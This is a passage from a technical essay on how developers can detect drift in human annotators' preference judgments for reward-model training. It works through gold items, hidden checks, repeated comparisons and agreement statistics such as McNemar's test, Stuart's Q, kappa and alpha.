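In the expression a·q + b·x + c·s, damaging a response makes q large. Suppose q is 4 and the good response is one unit shorter than the damaged one, so x is −1. The platform shuffles the on-screen order, so this example omits c·s. A careful annotator, with a = 1 and b = 0, has log-odds of 4 and chooses the good response 98.2% of the time. If the annotator's discrimination, a, halves, the log-odds fall to 2 and the rate falls to 88.1%. If b rises to 0.6 instead, the log-odds fall only to 3.4 and the rate to 96.8%.

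At these rates, the careful annotator would make about one mistake over 60 gold items, the one who has begun to favour length about two, and the inattentive one about seven. The difference between one mistake and two is too small to detect reliably, but the same rise in b across a whole workforce would bias the reward model towards long responses.

Some gold items would hide the change completely. If the bad response is made by shuffling words, both responses have the same length, so x is zero and b doesn't affect the score. If it is made by cutting a response short, the good response is longer, so the rise in b raises the score to 99.0%.

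The statistical model that a developer fits to the gold can have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues let annotators differ in only one number, which multiplies the reward difference just as a multiplies q, and interpret it as commitment to the work. Their model has no term for b, so an analyst using it would mistake any change of taste that did affect the answers for a change in effort.

### Gold that sets quality against length

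Developers can fix this by making the wrong response more attractive than the right one, for example by pairing a short, accurate answer with a much longer one that contains a checkable error. The queue also needs items in which the accurate answer is the long one. The last two rows of the table assume a quality gap of 2 and a length difference of two units.

| Gold item | Careful (a = 1, b = 0) | Less attentive (a = 0.5, b = 0) | Favours length (a = 1, b = 0.6) |
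|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged response, slightly longer than the good one | 98% | 88% | 97% |
| Better response much longer | 88% | 73% | 96% |
| Better response much shorter | 88% | 73% | 69% |

The scores in the last two rows fall together when attention falls, but move apart when the annotator starts to favour length. The developer can calculate both coefficients from the log-odds of the two scores. For the annotator who favours length, the log-odds are 3.2 when the better response is longer and 0.8 when it is shorter. Half their sum, 2, is a·q. Half their difference, 1.2, is b times the length difference, so b is 0.6. The developer can find b without knowing q, as long as q is the same in both arrangements. They can find c in the same way, by comparing scores when the better response appears first on the screen with scores when it appears second.

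RM-Bench's layout should keep q roughly equal. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes three correct and three incorrect responses to each prompt, with one of each in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed with formatting. Matching every correct response with every incorrect one gives nine pairs. The correct response has the simpler style in three "hard" pairs and the more elaborate style in three "easy" pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes the same split as a style bias that points against correctness or with it. The benchmark is for reward models, but a developer could show such pairs to people, provided no annotator saw enough pairs from one prompt to recognise it.

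Pairs like these can still have a clear answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) introduces LLMBar, a test set in which one output follows an instruction and the other does not. In its adversarial part, the wrong output tends to look better. Pairs of the paper's authors who had not written the items agreed on 95% of the adversarial examples they judged. The paper cites 63% agreement on MT-Bench, whose questions are more open-ended. Paid annotators would probably agree less often than the authors did.

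There is also evidence that such pairs expose a bias that other tests miss. According to *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024), language models fine-tuned as judges did well on test data like their training data but worse than random guessing on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. In the notation, a judge does worse than random guessing when the pull of style towards the wrong answer is stronger than a·q. Human annotators may have weaker biases than these models.

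A set of items that tests for a preference for length will not reveal a new preference for a warm tone. Detecting that requires pairs in which the correct answer is blunt and the wrong one is friendly. Developers also have to balance pairs where the correct answer is shorter with pairs where it is longer, because annotators who keep seeing short correct answers may learn to choose the shorter one.

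### When annotators can see the check

Even well-built gold items can mislead if annotators know when they are being checked. The classic evidence comes from psychology. In *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, Taplin and Reid (1973) paid 18 students to code behaviour in a film of mothers and children, using 19 categories for a person's behaviour and 7 for other people's reactions. Two of the experimenters made an answer key by coding the film independently, then replaying it until they agreed. Each student trained until she matched the key on at least 70% of entries for two days running, which took four or five sessions. She then coded a new five-minute segment each day.

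The experimenters told six of the students that nobody would check their work after training. They told another six that they would later check a random fifth of the coding sheets. The remaining six heard that only announced sessions would count, which turned out to be the third and sixth. On those days they wrote "to be checked" on every sheet. In fact, the experimenters scored all the students in every session.

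Average agreement with the key fell by 16 percentage points, from 81% in the last training session to 65% in the first session afterwards, and then stayed between 57% and 71%. All three groups declined, with no significant difference between them. The students with announced checks did significantly better on the check days than in the sessions before and after, while the other groups showed no such rise. In an earlier experiment with a more complex code, Reid (1970) found a fall of 25 points between the end of training and the first day of secret scoring.

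Part of the first fall in agreement may have come from the film. Agreement was lower on segments with more varied behaviour, and the students saw the segments in a fixed order, so the segments after training may have been harder. Differences in difficulty cannot easily explain the improvement on check days, because the other groups coded much the same segments without improving. The students in the announced-check group could evidently do better work than they usually did. A visible test therefore measures what annotators can do, and a developer who relies on it will overestimate the quality of unchecked work.

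Visible checks can also change the standard people apply. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (1973), two assessors each used a different version of the same code. Observers who knew which assessor was checking them agreed more with that assessor. When the checks were secret, they agreed substantially less with both assessors. An announced check can therefore change b as well as a.

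Of Taplin and Reid's three regimes, the random checks are the closest to hidden gold. The warning about these checks did not noticeably help, although with six students per group, the study could only have detected a large effect. Hidden gold may be better at measuring carelessness than at deterring it. Money could make it a stronger deterrent, but in Liu and colleagues' economic model, an annotator who earns a bonus for passing reduces effort towards the level needed to pass as the test becomes more precise. This result is theoretical, and in Hata and colleagues' experiment, a stricter pass mark did not significantly change accuracy.

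Visible gold is still useful for teaching. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues asked crowd workers to draw boxes around faces in photographs. They tried five ways of improving the work, including bonuses and extra pay for crowded images, and only gold with feedback helped. A refined version that added consequences for good and bad results raised accuracy by about 7% over the baseline. A developer can train annotators with visible gold and measure them with hidden gold, as long as the two sets contain different items.

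### When annotators recognise hidden gold

In a long campaign, annotators see the same gold items more than once. An annotator who gets six a day, five days a week, sees 360 in twelve weeks, so each item in a pool of 100 would appear three or four times. Someone who remembers the answers can keep a perfect score on gold items while their judgments on other items drift.

Workers can also identify gold items by sharing information. Checco, Bates and Demartini show in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that this works because the gold set is necessarily small, and that randomising the items or generating them automatically did not prevent it. In a test with data from a real platform, workers spent more time on the items they knew to be gold but did not neglect the others. Overall quality rose, but the gold score then measured work done with extra care.

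Developers can check their logs for signs that annotators recognize gold items. Annotators who do may spend unusually long on these items, or unusually little time if they remember the answers. They may also do better on old gold items than on new ones of the same difficulty. If an annotator scores 97% on items that have circulated for two months and 88% on new ones, the 88% is the better guide to their ordinary work.

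The remedy is to retire items after a few uses and replace them with new ones that resemble current work. The new items should run alongside the old ones for a while, so that a change in difficulty is not mistaken for drift. If the average quality gap between responses falls from 4 to 3, a careful annotator's score drops from 98% to 95% even though the annotator has not changed.

### When the answer key ages

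A change in guidelines can make some gold answers wrong. Suppose new guidelines put accuracy above helpfulness, which reverses the right answer to 12 of 60 gold items. If the developer keeps the old key, the score of a careful annotator who follows the new guidelines will fall from 98% to about 79%, while an annotator who ignores them will stay at 98%. The developer might then send the careful annotator for retraining instead of the one who ignored the change.

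To avoid this, the developer needs to record which guidelines each answer in the key is based on. When the guidelines change, experts can answer the affected items again, and the developer can score annotators with both keys. An annotator whose score drops with the old key but holds steady with the new one has adapted to the change. The frozen copies that Khan describes preserve the basis of past scores, but each new batch copies the trusted answers as they stand at the time, so the key stays current only if someone revises the old answers.

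Experts can drift too. In Qure.ai's system, new gold reflects how the trusted people work now. If they gradually change their standard, a steady annotator's score will fall, while an annotator who changes with them will appear steady. Replacing the experts can have the same effect suddenly. A developer can test for this by asking the experts to answer a sample of old gold again without seeing the key. Some reversals will be random inconsistency, but if most of them favour, say, the longer response, the experts' standard has changed, and that change may explain a fall in annotators' scores on newer gold.

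## What do repeated comparisons detect?

Gold items need a correct answer, which many preference comparisons do not have. A developer can instead have people judge an old comparison again and check whether the answer has changed. Anchor items are comparisons kept for this purpose, with the same prompt, responses and guidelines each time. A change in the answers therefore cannot be due to newer models, whereas it could have been in the Llama 2 campaign.

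The developer can run the check by asking annotators to repeat their own earlier comparisons, or by asking the current workforce to judge comparisons from an earlier period, regardless of who judged them originally. Educational testing organisations call the second method trend scoring. When an essay question appears in two years' tests, this year's markers also score a sample of last year's essays. The essays are the same, so a general shift in their marks must come from the marking. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) explain in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that if the shift is large, the organisation may have to treat the question as a new one or drop it.

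The two designs can give different results when staff leave. Suppose long-serving annotators show no trend when they repeat their own old comparisons, but the current workforce chooses the longer response more often than last spring's workforce did on the same pairs. Turnover is then the likely cause of the change, and retraining the long-serving annotators would not help.

### Separating inconsistency from drift

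Suppose an annotator judges 200 comparisons again, each with one response longer than the other, and changes 40 answers. Self-consistency, the share of answers that stay the same, is 80%. That figure alone is not enough to detect drift, because it doesn't measure whether the changes were toward longer or shorter responses.

| | Changes toward the longer response | Changes toward the shorter response | Self-consistency | McNemar's chi-square |
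|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency only | 20 | 20 | 80% | 0 |
| Drift toward length | 30 | 10 | 80% | 10 |

McNemar's test uses only the answers that changed. If u answers move toward the longer response and v move away from it, then

χ² = (u − v)² / (u + v)

Without drift, each change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. If 40 answers change and split 30 to 10, the chi-square statistic is 20²/40 = 10, and chance alone would produce a value that large about 0.2% of the time. When only a few answers change, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly, because the chi-square approximation is less accurate for small counts.

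The ratio of u to v also measures the size of the drift. Let p₁ be the chance that the annotator chooses the longer response the first time, and p₂ the chance the second time. The chance of a change toward length is (1 − p₁)p₂, and the chance of a change away from it is p₁(1 − p₂). Dividing one by the other gives

[p₂ / (1 − p₂)] ÷ [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] = e^δ

where δ is the rise in the log-odds of choosing the longer response. A ratio of 30 to 10 gives δ = ln 3, or about 1.1. If the responses differ by one unit of length, b has risen by 1.1. The quality gap has dropped out of the calculation, so the developer does not need to know which response was better. With only 40 changes the estimate is rough, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.8.

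The developer has to choose the direction before running the test, because sorting the same 40 changes by twenty different features will probably produce a false alarm. The test can also miss a fall in discrimination. If the longer response is better in half of the pairs, an annotator who becomes careless will make as many new errors toward length as away from it. The developer can detect such a fall by comparing repeats a few days apart early in the campaign with similar repeats late in the campaign. For pairs with a quality gap of 1, halving the discrimination a from 1 to 0.5 lowers the expected self-consistency from 61% to 53%.

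Pooling annotators can also hide drift. If one annotator makes 18 changes toward longer responses and 2 away from them, and a colleague does the reverse, the pooled count is 20 to 20, even though each annotator's counts give a chi-square of 12.8. The developer therefore needs a count for each annotator as well as the total.

### Ties and other extra answers

When annotators can call a tie, each comparison has three possible answers, and the question is whether the overall distribution of answers is the same on both dates. Statisticians call an unchanged distribution marginal homogeneity. In this example, an annotator has become more willing to choose between responses instead of calling a tie.

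| First answer | Later: longer | Later: tie | Later: shorter | First total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 60 | 5 | 5 | 70 |
| Tie | 15 | 30 | 15 | 60 |
| Shorter | 5 | 5 | 60 | 70 |
| Later total | 80 | 40 | 80 | 200 |

Ties have fallen from 60 to 40, and each of the other answers has gained ten. Stuart's Q, a test from 1955, combines these differences:

Q = dᵀV⁻¹d

The vector d holds the change in each category's total, leaving out one category because the three changes always add up to zero. Keeping "longer" and "tie" gives d = (10, −20). The matrix V describes how much these totals would vary without drift. Its diagonal entries count the answers that moved into or out of each category, 30 for "longer" and 40 for "tie". Its other entries are both −20, the negative of the number of answers that moved between the two categories. The result is Q = 10, and with three categories chance would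 produce a value at least that large about 0.7% of the time. With two categories, Q reduces to McNemar's formula.

A simpler test, the paired t-test, would miss this drift because it compares averages. If the developer codes "longer" as 1, a tie as 0 and "shorter" as −1, the average is zero on both dates. In *On the Performance of the Marginal Homogeneity Test to Detect Rater Drift*, Sgammato and Donoghue (2018) simulated trend scoring and found that the t-test had little power when shifts were balanced across categories, as they are here. Q had good power in all the conditions they simulated, and it flagged almost every item the t-test did.

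### How the choice of items can create false drift

Later work by the same two researchers limits that recommendation. McNemar's test, the t-test and Q all assume that the repeated items are a fair sample of the original work. Testing organisations often pick equal numbers of essays at each score instead, to get enough examples of rare scores. This can make steady markers appear to drift.

The same thing can happen with comparisons. Suppose an annotator chooses the longer response 70% of the time and never drifts. When they repeat their work, they change 15% of the answers that favoured the longer response and 35% of those that favoured the shorter one. In a representative sample of 200 comparisons, that makes 21 changes in each direction. But if the developer picks 100 comparisons of each kind, the annotator will change 35 answers to the longer response and only 15 to the shorter one. McNemar's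 chi-square is then 8, which looks like strong evidence of drift even though the annotator hasn't drifted.

Donoghue and Sgammato simulated this problem with samples of 50 to 1,000 essays. When the sample matched the original distribution of scores, the t-test and Q kept false alarms under control. When the sample had equal numbers of essays at each score, false alarms rose far above the intended rate. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, had already traced the error to the same wrong assumption about sampling.

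A developer who wants an uneven sample can correct for it with a baseline from the first period. Some comparisons need a second judgment soon after the first, before anyone has had time to drift. The developer then compares early and late repeats separately for each original answer, and weights the differences by how common that answer was:

E = Σ w_k(ȳ_k − x̄_k) / √(Σ w_k² s_k²)

Here k is the original answer, w_k is its share of the original work, x̄_k and ȳ_k are the averages of its early and late repeats, and s_k is the standard error of the difference between those averages. Suppose the early repeats show the rates above, from 100 comparisons of each kind. In another 100 of each kind late in the campaign, the annotator changes 10% of the "longer" answers and 50% of the "shorter" ones. The share choosing the longer response has risen by 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 = 8 percentage points. E is about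 2.1, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. In simulations by Donoghue and Sgammato, tests of this type gave false alarms about 2% of the time on average, regardless of how the essays were chosen. This weighted version detected real drift slightly more often than the alternatives.

Repeating only the items on which an annotator disagreed with the majority creates a larger false trend. An annotator with a fixed 80% chance of siding with the majority on every pair will side with the minority about 40 times in 200 comparisons. If the developer repeats only those 40, about 32 answers will change, all toward the majority, and the annotator will seem to have shifted toward the majority view. Repeating the other 160 would show about 32 changes away from the majority. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A quality team that sends back only disputed labels will see it in every annotator.

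Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which a person had scored an identical prompt and response more than once. They kept only cases whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how often people change their minds. The differences ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100, which shows how unstable a score can be when there is little to judge.

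PluriHarms has no identical repeats, so the researchers compared prompts with similar meanings. Of the 281 pairs of ratings for prompts they judged equivalent, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. Differences in wording could have caused many of these gaps, so the gaps are weak evidence of change over time.

### Close pairs make better anchors

Anchor items for detecting a change of taste work best when neither response is clearly better, unlike gold items, which work best when the right answer is clear. Suppose b, the annotator's weight on length, rises by 0.6, and the responses differ by one unit of length. If the two responses are equally good, 200 repeats will produce about 65 changes to the longer response and 35 to the shorter one. If the shorter response is better by four units, 200 repeats will produce about six changes to the longer response and three or four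 to the shorter one. The ratio is the same, e^0.6 or about 1.8, but the clear pairs yield too few changes to measure it.

Self-consistency is also lower on close pairs. An annotator with no preference between two responses will repeat their answer half the time, so low self-consistency on such pairs is not a sign of poor work. The developer should compare an annotator's self-consistency on these pairs with the rate on the same pairs earlier in the campaign.

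Old anchors can also lack the feature that annotators are starting to favour. If newer models end each response with a friendly summary, and none of the older responses has one, repeating the older comparisons cannot show that annotators have come to like such summaries. The developer has to add new anchors when the models change, and can track each set only from the date it was added.

### Memory and the time between judgments

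Annotators may remember what they chose. Suppose that in half of the repeats the annotator recalls the first answer and gives it again. The 30 and 10 changes in the earlier example fall to 15 and 5. Self-consistency rises from 80% to 90%, which overstates the annotator's reliability, and McNemar's chi-square falls from 10 to 5. The ratio is still three to one, so memory makes drift harder to detect but does not change its estimated size. Memory would bias the estimate only if annotators remembered some choices better than others, such as their choices of long responses.

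A second reading can also change a judgment. An annotator may notice an error in a long response that they missed the first time, and if this happens often, their choices will shift toward shorter responses even though their standard hasn't changed. In *Reliability of Listener Judgments of Infant Vocal Imitation*, listeners rated the same sounds in five trials, and the researchers tested each listener's consistency separately from changes in the level of their ratings. One listener's ratings differed between the first and third trials, but not among the third, fourth and fifth. The listener's standard may have settled, or the sounds may have become familiar. Trend scoring avoids this problem if the developer gives each old comparison to someone who has never seen it, but the result then includes differences between people.

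Hiding repeats among ordinary work and waiting longer before showing them both reduce the effect of memory. Swapping the positions of the two responses on the screen also makes a pair harder to recognise, but an annotator with a steady position bias will then change more answers. If the original order was random, these changes favour longer and shorter responses equally, so they lower self-consistency without creating the appearance of a drift toward length.

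The best interval between repeats depends on their purpose. Repeats within a session measure inconsistency, with little time for drift, while repeats months apart measure both together. Comparing the two rates only partly separates drift from inconsistency, because annotators also forget their earlier answers. If 20% of answers change after three days and 30% after three months, forgetting could explain the whole increase. It is harder to explain by forgetting why more answers would change in one direction than the other.

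### What re-rating studies have found

Few researchers have had people repeat preference comparisons. In the three-day experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had preferred one response chose it again in 68% of comparisons. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called the response much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance. Part of it may also come from the scale, on which a slight preference is one step from a tie and a strong preference is two.

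The researchers responded by using only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model. This probably removed some noise, but it also removed the close pairs, where a change in taste is easiest to see. Each pair compared a response that used stored facts about the participant with one that did not. The 24 changed answers could therefore have shown whether people were coming to like personal responses more or less, but the published rate does not show which way the answers changed.

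Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used hidden repeats in a study of writing style, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of "rather than" in natural language processing (NLP) papers as annoying, legitimate or unsure. They worked in two batches, and in each batch 40 items from early in the queue came back later under new identifiers, for a total of 80 repeats per annotator. One annotator gave the same label both times for 76% of the repeats, and the other did so for 84%.

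Those percentages are limited evidence of consistency, because most of the labels were the same. The more consistent annotator found only about 7% of the items annoying. Someone who marked a random 7% as annoying on each pass, and the rest as legitimate, would repeat their own label 87% of the time. In preference comparisons between two answers in shuffled order, random choices would repeat only about 50% of the time, so raw percentages from the two kinds of task are not comparable.

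Zamaraeva and colleagues also looked for drift between batches. One annotator, who reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, found 11.5% of the uses in 2026 papers annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a set labelled later. The other annotator's rate fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. But the later set contained different items, and each hidden repeat was in the same batch as its original. If the later set had included some items from the first batch, the researchers could have separated a change in the annotators from a change in the material.

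In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 annotators, including psychologists, teachers, parents and adolescents, to look for 20 techniques of social influence in AI-written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts in the first week and about 175 others over the next two weeks, then ended the campaign by labelling the first 30 again from scratch.

The total number of technique labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average only 65% of the labels for a technique stayed the same in the second pass. Annotators used "Labeling" 46% more often and "Liking" 25% less often, and the most common substitution was from "Liking" to "Labeling". A developer who tracked only the number of labels per text would have missed this shift between techniques. A test of marginal homogeneity, or McNemar's test for each technique, checks for such shifts.

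Experts were more consistent with themselves than non-experts, with an average self-agreement of 0.51 against 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers held a question-and-answer session after the first week, so they cannot tell how much of the change came from the session rather than from practice. The session used none of the texts as examples, so annotators could not have copied answers from it.

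The longest gaps are in a study of one person. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times per myth, with five weeks to ten months between passes. Agreement, measured on the same kind of scale, was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The expert had invented the categories, so unfamiliarity does not explain the changes. One reader and three texts are weak evidence about people in general, but the result shows that someone can be consistent on one part of a task and inconsistent on another. Preference annotators who also rate accuracy or tone therefore need a separate check on each rating.

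### Shared drift, and which judgment to trust

Repeats can reveal drift that all annotators share, because they compare current judgments with the same annotators' earlier ones or with those of an earlier workforce. If everyone comes to prefer longer responses, they will choose the longer response more often when they repeat a comparison. Agreement between annotators may reveal little about drift. In the study by Markiewicz and colleagues, it was 0.319 on the first pass and 0.327 on the second, a difference well within chance, although the use of some categories had shifted a great deal.

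An imbalance in the repeats does not show whether the earlier or the later judgment was better. A split of 30 to 10 toward longer responses gives the same chi-square whether annotators have become careless or more skilled. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* notes that it usually does not matter which group of markers scored better, because an adjustment for drift aims only to make the groups comparable. It does matter to a developer training a reward model, because the model will learn whichever standard the developer keeps.

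Markiewicz and colleagues tried to settle the question by training language models on each set of labels. A model's predictions scored 0.521 for overlap with the annotators' labels on the main texts when it had 30 examples from the first pass, and 0.536 when it had 30 from the second. The researchers take the higher score as a sign that the second-pass data is better. But the same annotators had labelled the main texts after the question-and-answer session, so those labels may follow the same standard as the second pass. A model would then score higher with the later examples even if the earlier labels were more accurate.

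## What does agreement between annotators detect?

Agreement between annotators can be measured on current work, whereas anchor items require someone to judge old comparisons again. The developer sends some comparisons to two or more people and counts how often they give the same answer. This requires neither a correct answer nor an earlier judgment. It works well for finding one annotator whose judgments have drifted from the others', but shared drift can leave agreement unchanged or even raise it. Agreement can also depend on how people work, such as whether they use the same AI tool.

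### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

In this example, two annotators have judged the same 100 comparisons, each with a longer and a shorter response.

| | Second annotator: longer | Second annotator: shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: longer | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| First annotator: shorter | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They gave the same answer 70 times, so percent agreement is 70%. Some of that would happen by luck. If each annotator chose at random but kept the same overall rates, both would choose the longer response in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of comparisons and the shorter one in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement of 54%:

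κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

The observed disagreement, D_o, is 30%. We find the expected disagreement, D_e, by pooling all 200 answers, of which 130 are "longer" and 70 "shorter", and calculating the chance that two answers drawn at random differ. That is 2 × 130 × 70 / (200 × 199), or 45.7%, so alpha is 0.34. Cohen's kappa is almost the same here, but it is for two annotators who judged the same items. Alpha allows any number of annotators and gaps in the data, which suits a campaign where each person sees a different part of the queue.

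Both statistics depend on how the developer codes the answers. If the developer records "left" and "right" instead of "longer" and "shorter", and the platform shuffles the order, each annotator will choose the left response about half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and the same 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.40. Changing the coding during a campaign could therefore look like a change in the annotators.

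### Tracking agreement by period, annotator and difficulty

An agreement score for a whole campaign can hide a decline. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The paper measures agreement with Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible labels. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, but the cumulative figure was still 0.76 at the end, which is "excellent" by a common convention.

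A rolling window avoids this by using only work from a recent period, such as the last four weeks, and moving forward each day. It still lags, so if agreement suddenly drops by 12 percentage points, a four-week window will show a drop of only about three points after the first week. A shorter window reacts faster but contains fewer comparisons. At 70% agreement, the standard error is about 2.3 points for 400 comparisons and 4.6 points for 100.

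The developer also needs to break the agreement figure down by annotator. In a workforce of 20 with equal workloads, each person is in only a tenth of the pairs. If one person's agreement with everyone else falls from 70% to 58%, the overall figure falls only to 68.8%. A table of agreement for every pair would show the whole 12-point fall, but it needs a lot of data. If 2,000 comparisons in the window each go to two annotators at random, each pair will share only about ten. Comparing each annotator with all the others combined gives about 200 comparisons per person, which is enough to notice a fall of that size.

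Annotators also agree less when the two responses are closer in quality, so the developer should compare periods within the same level of difficulty. The measure of difficulty has to come from outside the current labels, such as the gap between the two responses' scores from a reward model that stays fixed throughout the campaign. Sorting comparisons by how much the annotators agreed would be circular, because the "easy" group would always have high agreement.

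Annotators should not know which comparisons a colleague will also judge. If they do, agreement on those comparisons could overstate agreement in the rest of the work, as Taplin and Reid's experiment with announced checks suggests.

### Finding the annotator who differs

*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a table of agreement between each pair of annotators can reveal why overall agreement fell. Annotators with expertise in psychology judged whether news articles and Reddit posts expressed stigma about mental illness. Three experienced annotators judged 120 texts in the second round. In the third round, a newcomer replaced one of them, and the group judged 150 new texts.

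The researchers measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two possible answers, AC1's estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers. AC1 for the whole group fell from 0.62 to 0.22. In the table below, the "third annotator" in round 2 is the one who left, and in round 3 is the newcomer. The values in the last column come from applying the formula for Cohen's kappa to the published percentages.

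| Pair | AC1, round 2 | AC1, round 3 | Percent agreement, round 3 | Cohen's kappa, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both returning annotators | 0.52 | 0.49 | 69% | 0.23 |
| First returning annotator and third annotator | 0.51 | 0.08 | 54% | 0.19 |
| Second returning annotator and third annotator | 0.81 | 0.11 | 55% | 0.24 |

The third round also introduced a new rule for what counts as stigma. But the two returning annotators applied that rule to the same new texts, and their agreement with each other hardly changed. The fall in agreement came from the pairs that included the newcomer, who found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the other two.

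The overlap between their labels suggests that the newcomer mainly had a lower threshold for finding stigma. The published figures imply that the newcomer found stigma in 38 of the 45 texts where the first returning annotator had found it, and in 35 of the 37 where the second had. The newcomer also found it in many other texts. Cohen's kappa is about the same for all three pairs because it calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own rate of "yes" answers, which discounts much of the difference in threshold. A developer who tracked only Cohen's kappa would not have noticed that the newcomer labeled differently, so tracking each annotator's rate of each answer as well is safer.

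Agreement also fell because the third experienced annotator, who had agreed unusually closely with one colleague, left. Even if the newcomer had agreed with the returning annotators as well as they agreed with each other, the average AC1 across pairs would have fallen from 0.61 to about 0.49.

An established annotator whose threshold moved during a campaign would produce an agreement table similar to that of a newcomer with a different standard, but only the first is a case of annotator drift. The table also cannot show who is right. If the guidelines change and only one of 20 annotators follows the new ones, that annotator will appear to be the problem.

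### Why shared drift can leave agreement unchanged

Consider two annotators who independently choose the longer response with probability p in every comparison. They both choose it with probability p², and both choose the shorter one with probability (1 − p)². Their expected agreement is therefore

p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)²

The right-hand side depends on how far p is from one half, but not on whether p is above or below it, because the difference is squared. If both annotators move from p = 0.3 to p = 0.7, agreement is 58% before and after, even though the majority preference has reversed.

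| Chance of choosing the longer response | Agreement | Kappa, coded by screen side | Fitted reward gap in favour of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 58% | 0.16 | −0.85 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 52% | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 0.64 | 2.20 |

When p rises from 0.6 to 0.9, agreement rises from 52% to 82%. A manager might conclude that annotator training had worked, while the reward model was learning a much stronger preference for length. Small changes in p near one half barely affect agreement. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.6, agreement rises by only two percentage points, although the fitted reward gap rises from 0 to 0.41.

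Correcting for chance does not help. The kappa values in the table are for answers coded as left or right, in shuffled order, and are the same for p = 0.3 and p = 0.7. If the developer codes the answers as longer or shorter instead, the expected chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)², which equals the actual agreement, so kappa is zero in every row.

If only one annotator drifts from 0.3 to 0.7, the pair's agreement falls from 58% to 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. If the second annotator then drifts the same way, agreement returns to 58%. In a rolling window, the problem would appear to be resolved even though both annotators had drifted.

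In practice, p varies from one comparison to the next, because annotators also respond to quality. Suppose the quality gap is one unit in every comparison, and the better response is one unit longer in half of them and one unit shorter in the rest. Two careful annotators, who give quality a weight of a = 1 and length a weight of b = 0, choose the better response 73% of the time and agree with each other 61% of the time. If b rises to 0.6 for both, agreement rises to 72% when the better response is longer and falls to 52% when it is shorter. Average agreement is 62%, almost unchanged, but the annotators now choose the longer response in 62% of comparisons instead of 50%.

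Agreement can detect a loss of attention that annotators share. If discrimination halves for both annotators, their agreement falls from 61% to 53%, and so does their self-consistency. More closely matched pairs of responses would have the same effect.

### The time between two people's labels

These calculations assume that annotators work independently. The students who labeled tweets for Abdulmumin and colleagues may not always have done so. The researchers grouped the tweets by the time between the first and last of their three labels, and found a large difference between the groups.

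| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Randolph's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at about the same time have similar energy levels and interpretations, and that no sessions in between have shifted their standards. They recommend that all annotators finish each batch within a short period, such as 48 hours.

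But the time gap is hard to separate from the stage of the campaign. In the first two batches, the average gap was less than a day. In the seventh, which ran into the end of the semester, it was over 20 days. Tired or busy students could have both delayed their work and done it less carefully. If the gap itself matters, it should predict agreement even within a single batch, but the researchers do not report that comparison.

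They did look for signs of fatigue. Faster labelling did not predict disagreement on individual tweets, but two of the students gave longer runs of the same label in later batches, averaging between 1.7 and 1.9 labels by the end, up from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training. This could mean that the students had stopped thinking about each tweet, or that one label had become more common. If a batch were 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, a perfectly attentive annotator would average runs of about 1.85 with the tweets in random order.

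Copying or working together would also explain the near-perfect agreement on tweets that all three students labeled within a minute of each other. The platform hid the students' labels from one another, but it could not stop them from talking. A typical student took between 9 and 20 seconds per tweet, so a minute covers about three to seven tweets. To stay that close together on 901 tweets, all three would have had to start at about the same time and work in the same order at nearly the same speed, which could easily happen if they sat in the same room.

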